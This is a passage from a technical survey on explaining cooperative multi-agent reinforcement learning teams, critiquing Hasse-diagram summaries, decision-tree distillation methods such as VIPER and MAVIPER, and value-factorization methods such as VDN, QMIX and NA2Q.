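Users can leave out robots or tasks that don't interest them, but leaving out a robot also removes the arrows that come from its list. If a fifth robot had helped with A and then with B, only its list would show that A came first. A user who left out that robot because it was far away would see A and B as unordered.

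### What the theorem guarantees

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram of a single run is correct and complete, with both terms defined for each robot separately. A diagram is correct if, along every path, each robot's tasks appear in the same order as in its own list. It is complete if, for every robot, some path contains its whole list. In the example, the path start → A → C contains all of robot 1's list. It contains only part of robot 2's list, which is allowed, and the path start → B → C contains the rest.

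A diagram can be "correct" and "complete" under these definitions and still show an ordering that no log supports. If the example were redrawn as start → A → B → C, with D still on its own branch, the diagram would show robot 1 fighting the fire before robot 2 cleared the obstacle. It would meet both definitions because it would still preserve every robot's list. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out invented orderings. The program never draws them because it connects only consecutive tasks in one robot's list.

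The theorem also covers only the run that produced the logs. The robots' policies involve chance, so in the next run robot 4 might help with the rescue, or robot 2 might never reach the obstacle. To describe future behavior, Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many runs and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one.

### A hundred runs, a hundred diagrams

That suggestion fails for their largest rescue team. In 100 runs, nine robots with seven tasks produced 100 different diagrams, so all of them tie for most frequent. With about 7,000 equally likely diagrams, 100 runs would have an even chance of containing no repeats.

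Part of the variety comes from the names on the nodes. Two runs with the same order of tasks count as different if robot 3 replaced robot 5 at the fire. Boggess and colleagues find some regularity in the 100 diagrams, which have only six different numbers of arrows. But the number of arrows doesn't reliably indicate structure, because seven tasks in a strict sequence give seven arrows, and so do seven tasks that seven robots did separately in no known order.

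The paper also reports that the diagram for this team has 8 nodes on average, while the baseline, which draws a separate graph of task sequences for each robot, has 534. This comparison favors the diagram because its 8 nodes cover one run and the baseline's 534 cover 100. Diagrams for all 100 runs would have about 800 nodes in total. The number of completed tasks also largely determines the diagram's size, since it has one node for each completed task plus one for the start.

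Counting how often particular facts hold across 100 different runs would summarize them better than picking one run. The program could report, for example, that robot 2 took part in the rescue in 61 runs, or that the fire came before the rescue in 70 runs and after it in 5, with the order unknown in 25. Such counts can be stable even when no two whole diagrams match.

### "Must" and "may"

The program answers "when", "why not" and "what" questions using the diagrams from many runs. To answer "When do robots 1, 2 and 3 rescue the victim?", it finds each diagram in which those robots made the rescue, then checks whether a path connects each of the other tasks to the rescue. If one does, in either direction, the order of the two is known. Otherwise, the program marks the task as uncertain.

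It then uses the same Boolean minimization as the earlier programs to find a condition that separates the rescue from the other nodes. It enters uncertain tasks as "yes", so it tends to list too many conditions rather than too few. A template turns certain conditions into "must" and uncertain ones into "may". For the invented run, the answer would roughly be that the robots must deal with the fire and the obstacle first and may need to check the stairs.

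An operator who reads "may" can't tell whether robot 4's task was required for the rescue or irrelevant to it. The diagram is the same whether the three robots could reach the victim only because robot 4 had made the stairs safe, or robot 4 checked the stairs first by coincidence, or it checked them after the rescue.

"Must" has the same weakness as in the 2023 program, because it reflects only the recorded order. Some "must" conditions are also trivial. One of the paper's examples gives three conditions for agents 2 and 4 to complete task C: agent 2 must complete it, agent 4 must complete it, and task A must be complete. The first two restate the question. Boggess and colleagues also don't specify which word the answer uses when a task is connected to the rescue in some runs but not in others.

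For "why not" questions, the program makes the same kind of comparison as the 2022 program. If a user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is complete, the answer might be that task B may need to be completed.

For "what" questions, such as what the robots do after checking the stairs, the program lists every task that an arrow connects directly from the stairs and, separately, every task with no known order relative to the stairs. The screen in the user study described the first list as tasks that "will be completed next". But the program adds a task to that list if it came next in any run, so a task that came next in only one of 100 runs is still described this way. For nine food-collecting agents with nine tasks, the list had eight entries, which may have been every task except the one in the question.

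### When every condition is a "may"

These are the numbers of conditions in the "when" answers for the largest team in each setting, based on 100 runs. The baseline explains each robot separately and then merges the results.

| Team | Agents | Tasks | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Baseline conditions (all "must") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Food collection | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
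| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The warehouse answer contains no "must". Four robots and 19 tasks make only 76 robot-task pairs, so the 153 conditions probably include repeats.

Boggess and colleagues attribute this to "highly asynchronous execution". The diagrams suggest a more specific cause, which is that the warehouse robots shared almost no tasks that could link one log to another. The diagrams average 20 nodes and 19 arrows, which leaves exactly one arrow into each task, whereas a task shared by two robots that had been working separately would normally have two. A smaller warehouse team, with three robots and four tasks, also got no "must" conditions and two "may" conditions, so the number of tasks does not fully explain the result.

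The 153 "may" conditions are of little use to an operator, because they don't help decide which delivery to do first or predict which will come next. They are compatible with a team whose deliveries are all independent and with one where robot 2 can't get to a shelf until robot 1 has moved out of the way. It would be more useful to tell the operator, in one sentence, that the logs contain no evidence that any delivery has to wait for another.

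The program could often give a more definite answer than "may" by looking for counterexamples. If robot 1 delivers item C before item D in even one run, D isn't a requirement for C. The researchers could also have used the simulator to record the step at which each task finished. If D came before C in only about half of the runs, the program could drop D from the answer. If D always came first, the "may" would be worth investigating. They don't report checking their "may" conditions this way.

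### Two small user studies

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people and the answers on 21, fewer than the 116 and 88 in their earlier studies. They recruited both groups through university mailing lists and paid participants bonuses for answering correctly. Each person used both the new method and a baseline.

Participants in the summary study saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about task order, rather than a Hasse diagram. The screen showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, with the share of runs for each and a red border around the most common. The baseline was the side-by-side charts described in the opening section, which can mislead viewers about the team.

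People answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline, a statistically significant difference. The questions asked whether certain robots can complete a task, which robots are most likely to complete it, and whether one task must always come before another. Three plans provide little evidence for answering the last kind of question. They can show that an order is not fixed, but even if the fire comes first in all three, it may come last in other runs.

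Participants rated the new summaries slightly higher than the baseline for completeness, but their ratings of the other six qualities showed no significant difference, even though they learned their scores on the questions before rating the summaries. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants may have been more used to flowcharts like the baseline's.

The second study used a rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. Each person answered two questions of each type with each method. Gains were large for all three types: the effect sizes (the average gain divided by how much the gain varied between people) were 2.2 for "when", 3.0 for "why not" and 2.7 for "what". With only two questions per type, effects this large mean nearly everyone improved by a similar amount. Participants also rated the new answers significantly higher on all seven qualities, and the extra conditions did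 not slow them down.

Some of that gain comes from the design of the questions. On the sample "what" screen, the explanation lists the victim and the obstacle as tasks that will come next and the fire as one that may. People then select every task that could occur, so they can copy the right answer from the explanation. The baseline lists only tasks it treats as certain, so its readers could easily miss the fire. The "why not" questions required more reasoning, because people read an explanation of a failure on one map and then judged whether a robot would succeed on a second, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". Boggess and colleagues call all of these prediction questions, but they don't report running the team to check the answers.

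No participant in the study read an answer like the one for the warehouse. In a doctoral abstract written before the 2025 paper, Boggess expected explanations of decentralized teams to be long and repetitive, and proposed having a language model condense them without changing anything crucial. The 2025 paper leaves this to future work. But a shorter version of 153 "may" conditions would still be a list of possibilities, and if the model dropped the word "may", it would turn them into false requirements.

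## Team policies rewritten as decision trees

The programs for rescue robots build their explanations from recordings of what a team did. Another approach is to replace each agent's neural network with something a person can read, usually a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the situation that leads to an action. In some small games, teams of trees keep much of the skill of the networks they copy, as long as the training takes teammates into account. But researchers have mostly judged the trees by how well they play, and the main studies of teams did not test whether people can use them to make predictions.

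### Copying one network into a tree

The main work on teams extends VIPER, a distillation method for single agents that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) present in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER starts from a network that already plays well and repeats four steps:

1. Play several games with the current policy and record every situation. The network plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays after that.
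2. Label each situation with the action the network would take there, and add it to everything collected so far.
3. Draw a training set from the collection, favoring situations where a mistake would be expensive.
4. Fit a new tree to that training set.

After a fixed number of rounds (80 in one experiment), VIPER keeps the tree that does best in a final check. The trees have to play their own games because their mistakes lead them into situations that the network rarely reaches, so the network's games alone would provide few examples of how to recover.

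In step 3, the chance of drawing a situation s is proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a). This is the gap between the reward the network predicts and the reward it predicts after the worst action. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the formula is the same as the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose video clips. The weighting made the trees much smaller. In the game Pong, VIPER got a perfect score with 769 nodes (questions and final actions together), while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

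The weighting also makes VIPER look for a tree that plays well, which may not be the tree that best describes the network. Bastani and colleagues give an example that is essentially a corridor. The best policy walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a prize. A policy that always walks left matches it at every step but one, misses the turn and gets nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with it almost everywhere but collects a prize nearly as large at the other end. The policy that walks right is the better replacement for the best policy, but it is a poor explanation of it, because an observer who relied on it would look for the agent at the wrong end of the corridor.

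A copy can also have faults of its own. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. An automated checker then found a starting position from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball, a fault the original network did not have. The researchers examined the tree's choices in that position and added one question at the top, a repair that would be much harder to make by hand in a network. They then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

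### Two accurate trees that pick the same target

The simplest way to extend VIPER to a team is to run it separately for each agent while the teammates keep using their networks. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this version IVIPER. It works well for replacing a single agent. If every agent is replaced, however, each tree has to work with other trees after learning to work with neural networks.

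An invented example shows what can go wrong. Two drones must cover two targets, A and B, and the neural team always sends one drone to each. If the drones start nearer to different targets, each goes to its nearer one. If both start nearer to the same target, drone 1 goes to A and drone 2 goes to B. Suppose each tree can check only which target one of the drones is nearer to. Each cell in the last three columns gives drone 1's target and then drone 2's.

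| Starting position | Share of games | Networks | Separate trees | Coordinated trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 nearer A, drone 2 nearer B | 35% | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Drone 1 nearer B, drone 2 nearer A | 35% | B, A | B, A | B, A |
| Both nearer A | 15% | A, B | **A, A** | A, B |
| Both nearer B | 15% | A, B | **B, B** | B, A |

Each separate tree sends its drone to the nearer target. Its choice matches its network's in 85% of games, the best a one-question tree can do here. But in the 30% of games where the two drones need to coordinate, they both pick the same target.

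In the coordinated pair, drone 1's tree is unchanged. Drone 2's tree tests which target drone 1 is nearer to and sends drone 2 to the other one. That tree also matches its network in 85% of games, so a method that scores each tree alone would not prefer it. Yet the coordinated pair covers both targets every time. In the last row, both of its trees differ from their networks, but the drones still go to different targets.

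With two questions, each tree could copy its network exactly. Milani and colleagues say the problem is most apparent when the trees have to be shallow, as they do if people are going to read them.

### Growing the trees together

MAVIPER changes IVIPER in three ways. All the agents use their trees when they play games to collect data, so the trees learn from situations that a team of trees gets into. When MAVIPER weights each situation, it averages over what the teammates might do instead of assuming that they act as their networks would. It also grows all the trees together, adding one level to each in turn.

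While growing one tree, the algorithm predicts what each teammate's finished tree will do, using a temporary tree to fill in the missing levels. It then discards situations that too many trees would get wrong, because one agent's correct action may help little if its teammates make mistakes. In the experiments, it kept situations that at most one tree would get wrong.

A stricter version of this rule would solve the drone problem. The algorithm would discard the 15% of games that drone 1's tree gets wrong. In the remaining games, drone 1's position predicts drone 2's action perfectly, but drone 2's own position does not, so the algorithm would choose the coordinated tree.

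Milani and colleagues tested the method in three simulated games. In physical deception, two defenders must cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three targets without colliding. In predator–prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey.

The table gives results for trees at most four questions deep. The first three rows use neural opponents. The navigation scores come from a later test in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025).

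| Team and measure | Separate trees (IVIPER) | Joint trees (MAVIPER) | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders: games in which they covered both targets | 32% | 76% | 90% |
| Predators: touches per game (higher is better) | 0.88 | 1.37 | 2.54 |
| Prey: touches per game (lower is better) | 3.36 | 2.78 | 2.54 |
| Navigation: total penalty (lower is better) | 160.9 | 144.4 | 122.7 |

The joint trees did better than the separate trees in every row, but predators using joint trees caught prey only about half as often as the neural predators.

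Separate trees look much better when researchers test them one at a time. A single IVIPER tree with up to six questions, placed among neural teammates, kept at least 75% of the team's performance in every role except the adversary's. When IVIPER trees controlled both defenders, the pair covered both targets about a third as often as the neural pair, though these trees were shallower.

Milani and colleagues also looked at which features the defenders' trees used, averaged over five training runs. With MAVIPER, defender 1's tree mostly used the position of target 2, and defender 2's mostly used the position of target 1. With IVIPER, both trees mostly used the position of the real target. The MAVIPER trees revealed a division of labor, but only when someone compared the two defenders.

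The overlap in the IVIPER trees may also have shown the adversary which target was real. The neural adversary reached the real target in 77% of games against separate trees, 71% against joint trees and 62% against neural defenders.

### Copies that outperform the original

Growing trees together is slow, so Chen and colleagues' method, HYDRAVIPER, returns to fitting each tree separately but draws one set of training situations for the whole team. It favors situations where the networks' joint action is much better for the team than the worst joint action. In the navigation game, HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER's score in about three and a half minutes instead of nearly six hours.

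Comparing joint actions takes more computation as teams grow. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on simulated traffic lights, where each agent controls one intersection. The seven intersections have 1,944 joint actions. When they split the intersections into two groups of neighbors, the larger group had 72 joint actions, and the trees performed about as well as before.

These are the lengths of the traffic queues, where lower is better:

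| Road | Intersections | Neural networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne | 3 | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt | 7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

MAVIPER did worst on both roads, although its margin of error overlaps with IVIPER's, so growing trees together does not always help. On the Ingolstadt road, HYDRAVIPER's trees clearly did better than the networks they were meant to copy.

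This is a good result for a city that wants to use the trees themselves to run its lights. But trees that outperform the networks they copy must act differently in some situations, so they are a less reliable guide to what the networks do. Milani and colleagues say they compared how well the trees and networks performed, not how similarly they behaved. A high score in either study is therefore not evidence of high fidelity.

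### Size against accuracy

The tree size needed depends on the task. To keep a pole upright on a moving cart, VIPER needed a tree with one question and two possible actions. In Pong, a tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21 points, and scoring all 21 took 769 nodes. For a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned about 96% of the network's reward.

Some of the trees' size is unnecessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches from trees after distillation. Both papers deal with single agents.

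For teams, accuracy can require very large trees. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the policies of five to seven drones that send each other messages into decision trees, which matched the original networks' actions 97.9% of the time. If the trees' mistakes are independent, five of them would match the team's joint action about 90% of the time. Each decision takes at most 15 questions, but each tree contains about 1,800, or about 9,000 for a team of five. A person could trace one drone's decision but could hardly keep the whole team's trees in mind.

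Farooq and Iqbal built the trees mainly for a model checker, the kind of program that checks plans in the 2023 rescue-robot work. The checker confirmed 16 of 18 properties, including a collision probability of 0.3% against a limit of 1%. The researchers then simulated the original networks, whose safety results differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points. Model checking is a sensible use for trees that are too large to read.

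The trees also depend on features that people designed. When Farooq and Iqbal gave the trees only the drones' raw observations, such as position and speed, the trees matched the networks 78.2% of the time. The higher figure required 50 candidate features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within communication range.

### Ranked arguments

Kazhdan, Shams and Liò (2020), in *MARLeME*, used another readable form, approximating a team with ranked arguments of the form "if this condition holds, this agent should do this". Their main test was a simulated soccer game in which three trained players, the takers, try to win the ball from four hand-programmed keepers. The arguments came from earlier work on the game. For example, the taker closest to the ball holder should tackle, and a taker should mark a keeper who is far from all the takers.

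MARLeME learns only the ranking of the arguments. Whenever a taker acts, MARLeME raises the arguments that recommended that action relative to those that applied but recommended something else. Where the recordings do not determine the order, it uses a default ranking supplied by the user.

When the extracted model plays, two arguments conflict if they recommend different actions to one taker or the same action to two takers. The model then follows the higher-ranked argument. The second kind of conflict makes the model less likely to send two takers to mark the same keeper. People wrote that rule, so it is not something the team learned.

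Kazhdan and colleagues inferred each taker's role from its five highest-ranked arguments. All three takers rank tackling the ball holder first. After that, taker 1 marks keeper 2 or 3, taker 2 marks keeper 3, and taker 3 marks keeper 4. The models chose the same action as the takers 86%, 68% and 84% of the time, so taker 2's description comes from a model that chose a different action about a third of the time. If the errors are independent, all three models match their takers at once about half the time. The team using the extracted models took slightly longer to win the ball than the original takers, averaging 10.7 seconds against 9.6.

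The rankings also don't show how often each argument applies. Only one of the three takers can be closest to the ball at a given moment, so at least two are always acting on a lower-ranked argument.

### Rules and programs

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) learns the rules instead of ranking rules that people wrote. People supply only a vocabulary, such as "requested shelf" and "north", and a program searches for the shortest set of rules that fits recorded pairs of situations and actions. One rule for a warehouse robot is to go forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

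The researchers describe the rules as readable and apparently meaningful, but the rules accounted for few of the robots' choices. The "activation rate", how often the rules recommend the action a robot took, peaked at almost 30% for the two warehouse robots. This measure is lenient, because the rules can recommend several actions at once and any match counts.

Short rules can still be hard to read correctly. Under one rule, a robot carrying nothing loads a shelf if a requested shelf is at distance zero to the east and to the south. This presumably means that the robot is in the shelf's cell, but the paper explains the rule as applying when the robot is one cell directly below the shelf.

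Veronese and colleagues also compared the rules of two defenders in a version of the physical-deception game. The two defenders' rules differed from each other nearly as much as from the adversary's. The researchers think the defenders most likely had complementary roles, such as covering different targets. This is consistent with the MAVIPER defenders, but the rules could also differ because they describe the defenders inaccurately. Recordings would show which target each defender covered.

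Researchers also write policies as computer programs. Saulières describes a method that searches for programs close to a trained network and keeps the one that earns the most reward. Programs also become harder to read as they grow, so *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of four.

Newer work on teams uses language models to write the code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a language model reads the other agent's source code and revises its own agent's code in response. The paper tests this in simple coordination games and a food-collecting game. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) gradually improves programs for multi-player games.

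These programs are the policies themselves, not copies, but a reader can still misread them. *RELIC* (2026), which generates a program for each role in a team, warns that "a plausible-looking expression is not itself evidence of utility". The generated programs contain redundant branches and constants that suit only one problem. The surest way to tell whether a line matters is to delete it and run the team again. However, complete programs let a reader check whether three roles differ or all follow the same rule of thumb.

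### From one tree per agent to a team's plan

Even a perfect tree gives only one agent's next action. To work out where three navigation agents will end up, a reader has to go through all three trees, move the agents, and repeat this at every step. With trees four questions deep and games of 25 steps, the reader has to answer up to 300 questions while keeping track of every agent's position and speed.

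A single tree that outputs joint actions for the whole team would show which robots act together. But a team has far more joint actions than one robot has actions, so the tree might need many more branches. It would also test for things that no single robot can see. It would still cover only one step at a time, so a reader who wanted to know the order of tasks would also need a summary of whole runs.

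Milani and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of six because small trees "are considered interpretable". A tree of that depth can contain up to 63 questions, and they did not test whether people can understand one. Bastani, Kazhdan, Chen and their colleagues did not run tests with people either, and Veronese and colleagues leave user-centered evaluation to future work.

These papers mostly rely on secondhand evidence that people understand trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* claims that studies with people consistently favor trees over neural policies, but it cites works from 2014 and 2017, before VIPER existed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Silva and colleagues as evidence that shallow trees are easier to understand than deep networks, but this is a weak test because almost anything is easier to understand than a deep network.

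The capture-the-flag study by Siu, Leahy and Mann is less encouraging, because its participants did not score significantly better with decision trees than with formulas or English. But their task was harder than following a tree from one situation to one action.

A direct test would show people a team's trees and a new situation, then ask them to predict the joint action and each agent's position ten steps later. It could also include pairs of trees like the drones' separate ones, which each look sensible alone, and measure how many readers notice that both drones will go to the same target.

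## StarCraft squads: splitting a team's value into shares

In a team trained with value factorization, each agent has its own learned value. Researchers have mostly tested such teams in small StarCraft II battles. In the two best-known methods, the values do not measure contributions, because very different sets of values produce exactly the same team behavior, even though a high value looks like a sign that the agent is doing a lot for the team. Some later methods are designed to be easier to interpret, and the shares they assign to agents are more plausible. Splitting the reward by type instead of by agent is better justified, but in a study of 124 people it helped them describe an agent more than it helped them predict what the agent would do.

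### One agent for each unit

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles between two small armies. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. The game's hand-coded AI controls the enemy. All the agents receive the same reward, so an agent whose unit hides at the back gets as much as one whose unit kills three enemies.

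The original challenge has 14 scenarios, according to *SMACv2* (2022), which presents a revised version. In some, the armies are identical. In others, the enemy has extra units, and a few require a particular trick. For example, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, have to "kite" five Zealots, which fight at close range, by repeatedly shooting and stepping back out of reach.

A central controller would need a value for every joint action. When eight Marines fight eight enemies, each living Marine can stop, move in four directions or attack one of the eight enemies. That gives each Marine up to 13 actions and the team up to about 816 million joint actions. Even with a perfect table of those values, a Marine that can see only part of the battlefield would not know what to do.

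Letting each Marine learn alone from the shared reward also works badly. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) found both approaches unsatisfactory, and notes that individual learners mostly see rewards that come from other agents' actions. Its alternative, value decomposition networks (VDN), learns one value per agent and adds them up:

Q_tot = Q₁(τ₁, u₁) + Q₂(τ₂, u₂) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ)

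Here τᵢ is what agent i has seen and done so far, and uᵢ is its action. The sum is largest when each agent picks its own highest-valued action. The eight Marines therefore compare 104 numbers instead of 816 million, and they don't need to communicate.

### Why the shares are not unique

*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN as assigning credit according to how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return. Each Qᵢ can be read as agent i's share of the credit in this sense, but a high value does not show that the agent caused the return. For example, a Marine at the back may get a high value without firing a shot, because it can see that every enemy is nearly dead and a win is likely.

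A bigger problem is that the values could have been quite different. In this invented example, the second split adds 5 to everything Marine 1 does and subtracts 5 from everything Marine 2 does:

| | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Marine 1 attacks | 6 | 11 |
| Marine 1 retreats | 4 | 9 |
| Marine 2 attacks | 3 | −2 |
| Marine 2 retreats | 2 | −3 |
| Team total if both attack | 9 | 9 |

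Both Marines still prefer to attack, and the two splits give the same total for each of the four joint actions. Marine 2 seems to help a little in the first split and to be a burden in the second. The splits are indistinguishable in training, which compares the total with the reward just received plus the total at the next step, and uses the individual values only through their sum. Which split the networks end up with depends on things like their starting weights.

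The size of the shift can also change during a battle, because the agents' networks have memory and can in effect count steps. Marine 1's value could be 5 too high early on and 5 too low near the end. A plot of the two marines' values over time would then seem to show Marine 2 taking over from Marine 1 when it hadn't.

In both splits, the gap in value between a Marine's own actions in the same situation is 2 for Marine 1 and 1 for Marine 2. If the sum is accurate, an observer can therefore conclude that the team loses more when Marine 1 retreats than when Marine 2 does.

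A unique split needs an extra rule, such as Shapley values. These average what an agent adds to every smaller group of teammates it could join, so computing them requires estimating how those groups would perform.

### QMIX

*QMIX* (2018) starts from the observation that agents can choose consistently without a plain sum. It is enough that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises:

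Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

A small "mixing network" computes f. Its weights are never negative, which guarantees the condition. A second network sets those weights from the full state s of the battle, so the same Marine's value can count for much more in one situation than in another. In Rashid and Samvelyan's experiments, QMIX beat VDN, especially on harder maps and with mixed types of units.

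QMIX's values are even less informative than VDN's. If training doubled all of Marine 1's values, the mixing network could halve them again, and the team would behave identically. So a Marine's values by themselves show how it ranks its actions, but not how much better one action is than another. The mixing network could restore some of that information, but it is used only during training.

### A game that no such mixing can represent

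Sometimes no split is accurate. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses a one-step game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. I will call the actions charge, hold and retreat, though the original game has no story. The agents get 8 if both charge, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

Whether agent 1 should charge depends on what agent 2 does. If agent 2 charges, agent 1 gets 8 for charging and −12 for anything else. If agent 2 holds, agent 1 gets −12 for charging and 0 for holding. QMIX gives agent 1 one value for charging and one for holding. The action with the higher value must produce at least as high a total whatever agent 2 does, so QMIX can't represent a preference that flips with agent 2's choice.

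The best QMIX can do is approximate. The table compares the approximation printed in the paper with another one that also satisfies QMIX's condition:

| Outcome | True payoff | Fit in the paper | Another fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge (1 combination) | 8 | −12 | 8 |
| One charges alone (4 combinations) | −12 | −12 | −6 |
| Neither charges (4 combinations) | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 400 | 288 |

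With the first fit, neither agent charges, so the team misses its best outcome. Someone reading the values would conclude that charging is the worst thing either agent can do. With the second fit, both agents correctly charge, but charging alone looks no worse than holding back, so an observer couldn't tell that the plan is disastrous if only one agent charges.

The paper presents the first fit as the one QMIX's objective selects, but the second has a lower squared error over all nine combinations, which is the measure the paper uses. The general point still holds if the penalty for charging alone is larger. With a penalty of −20 instead of −12, some approximations that get the plan wrong have a total error of about 627, while the best one that gets it right has 800.

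*Weighted QMIX* deals with this by giving the best joint actions more weight in training. Rashid and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, this always recovers the right plan, and the weighting also improved results on a predator–prey game and some SMAC maps. But they acknowledge that the estimates for low-weighted joint actions are probably less accurate. As with VIPER's decision trees, the change improves the team's play but makes its values describe the alternatives less accurately, so they are less useful for answering someone who asks "why not?"

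More general mixing methods exist, but *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cautions that a factorization like QMIX's may not be possible for every problem.

### Shares for agents and pairs

Some researchers have tried to make the mixing readable. Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA2Q*, replace QMIX's mixing network with a sum of separate terms, one for each agent and one for each pair:

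Q_tot = f₀(s) + Σ αᵢ fᵢ(Qᵢ) + Σ αᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(Qᵢ, Qⱼ)

Each f is a small network whose output can only rise when its inputs rise, so the agents can still choose actions separately. The weights α depend on the situation and add up to 1. A researcher can plot each fᵢ as a curve and each fᵢⱼ as a heatmap, and read αᵢfᵢ as agent i's contribution at that moment.

Three Stalkers need six terms, three for single agents and three for pairs. Ten units on a larger map need 55, and giving every group its own term would take 1,023. In tests on three maps, adding terms for groups of three improved the team's performance, but Liu, Zhu and Chen stopped at pairs because larger groups are hard to plot.

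Readability did not seem to cost performance. Across 12 SMAC maps and nine competing methods, NA2Q was the best or close to it.

The researchers then looked at moments from a battle between three Stalkers and five Zealots. When agent 3 ran away from its teammates, its contribution was lower than theirs. When agent 2 was kiting, its contribution was 1.089. When agents 1 and 3 surrounded an enemy together, their pair term was much higher than the other pairs'. In a similar scene, QMIX's values were roughly equal for all three agents.

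These readings match what a viewer would say about the scene, but they have the same weakness as VDN's. Because the weights α add up to 1, adding 1 to every f and subtracting 1 from the baseline f₀ leaves the total unchanged. The team behaves the same way, but the ranking of the agents can change. For example, if agent 1 has a weight of 0.1 and a contribution of 0.4, and agent 2 has a weight of 0.3 and a contribution of 0.3, their contributions become 0.5 and 0.6, which puts agent 2 ahead. The researchers observe that a pair's contribution is close to 0 when the two agents do not cooperate, but the formula does not guarantee that 0 means "no contribution".

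In practice, training may produce similar shares each time. Liu and colleagues trained ten teams from different random starts and found that the curves for single agents differed little. However, because the teams had the same design, they could also have the same bias.

The shares themselves also need explaining. Averaged over many battles, agent 2's contribution was mostly negative, even though the researchers call its kiting a crucial trick for winning. They suggest this is because kiting gets agent 2 killed early, and dead units have low values. That makes sense if the value measures future reward, since a dead unit can't earn any, however much it did before it died. But an observer who used the number to judge agent 2's play would blame the unit that may have won the battle.

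### Trees with a weight for each agent

*MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method by some of the same researchers, uses decision trees both to choose actions and to mix values. Unlike the trees in the previous section, these "soft" trees test a weighted sum of all the agent's observations at each question, and the result is a probability of going left instead of a yes or no. The trees also take the agent's memory of earlier steps as an input. The team's value is a weighted sum of the agents' values, Q_tot ≈ Σ WᵢQᵢ, with positive weights that add up to 1.

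Each tree is only three questions deep, but each agent's value combines 32 trees. For the smallest map, with three Marines a side, the whole model has 20,880 learned numbers. That is fewer than QMIX's 46,058, but still too many for a person to read.

The trees performed about as well as VDN. On three hard maps, the full method won between 72% and 85% of battles, and a version with VDN's sum and ordinary networks won between 74% and 82%. These differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

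Liu and colleagues tested whether the trees' feature rankings were accurate. On a map with two Stalkers and three Zealots a side, blanking out the 10% of observations that the trees ranked least important left the win rate at 100%, while blanking out the top 10% cut it to 41%. The ranking was less reliable on a map where five Marines face six, since blanking out even the bottom 5% lowered the win rate from 63% to 49%.

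They report no similar test of the agents' weights and instead compare the weights with scenes from the battles. In one scene, two Zealots that were fighting had weights of 0.23 each, while a third that had fallen behind had 0.16. At the start of another battle, a healing unit had the highest weight.

However, an agent's weight is how much the team's value would rise if that agent's value rose by 1, not the agent's share of the team's value. A Zealot with a weight of 0.23 and a value of 1 adds 0.23 to the total, while one with a weight of 0.16 and a value of 3 adds 0.48, so ranking them by weight would put them in the wrong order.

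Liu and colleagues also had twenty non-experts look at 22 frames for each of three methods and rate the credits from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. MIXRTs averaged 4.05, VDN 3.26 and QMIX 3.00, and the differences were statistically significant. The participants also took the least time with MIXRTs.

On the rating scale, a 5 meant that the credits matched the combat well and a 1 meant that they were misleading. Raters had no way of knowing the units' true contributions, so they were judging how well the credits agreed with what they could already see. They would probably have given a low rating to a correct but surprising credit, such as one for a retreating unit that was drawing enemies away. The study also did not ask anyone to predict what a unit would do next.

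### Splitting the reward by type

Reward decomposition divides expected reward by what it is for. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed it as an explanation for single agents. The designer lists reward types, such as damage dealt and damage taken, and the agent learns a separate value for each type c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

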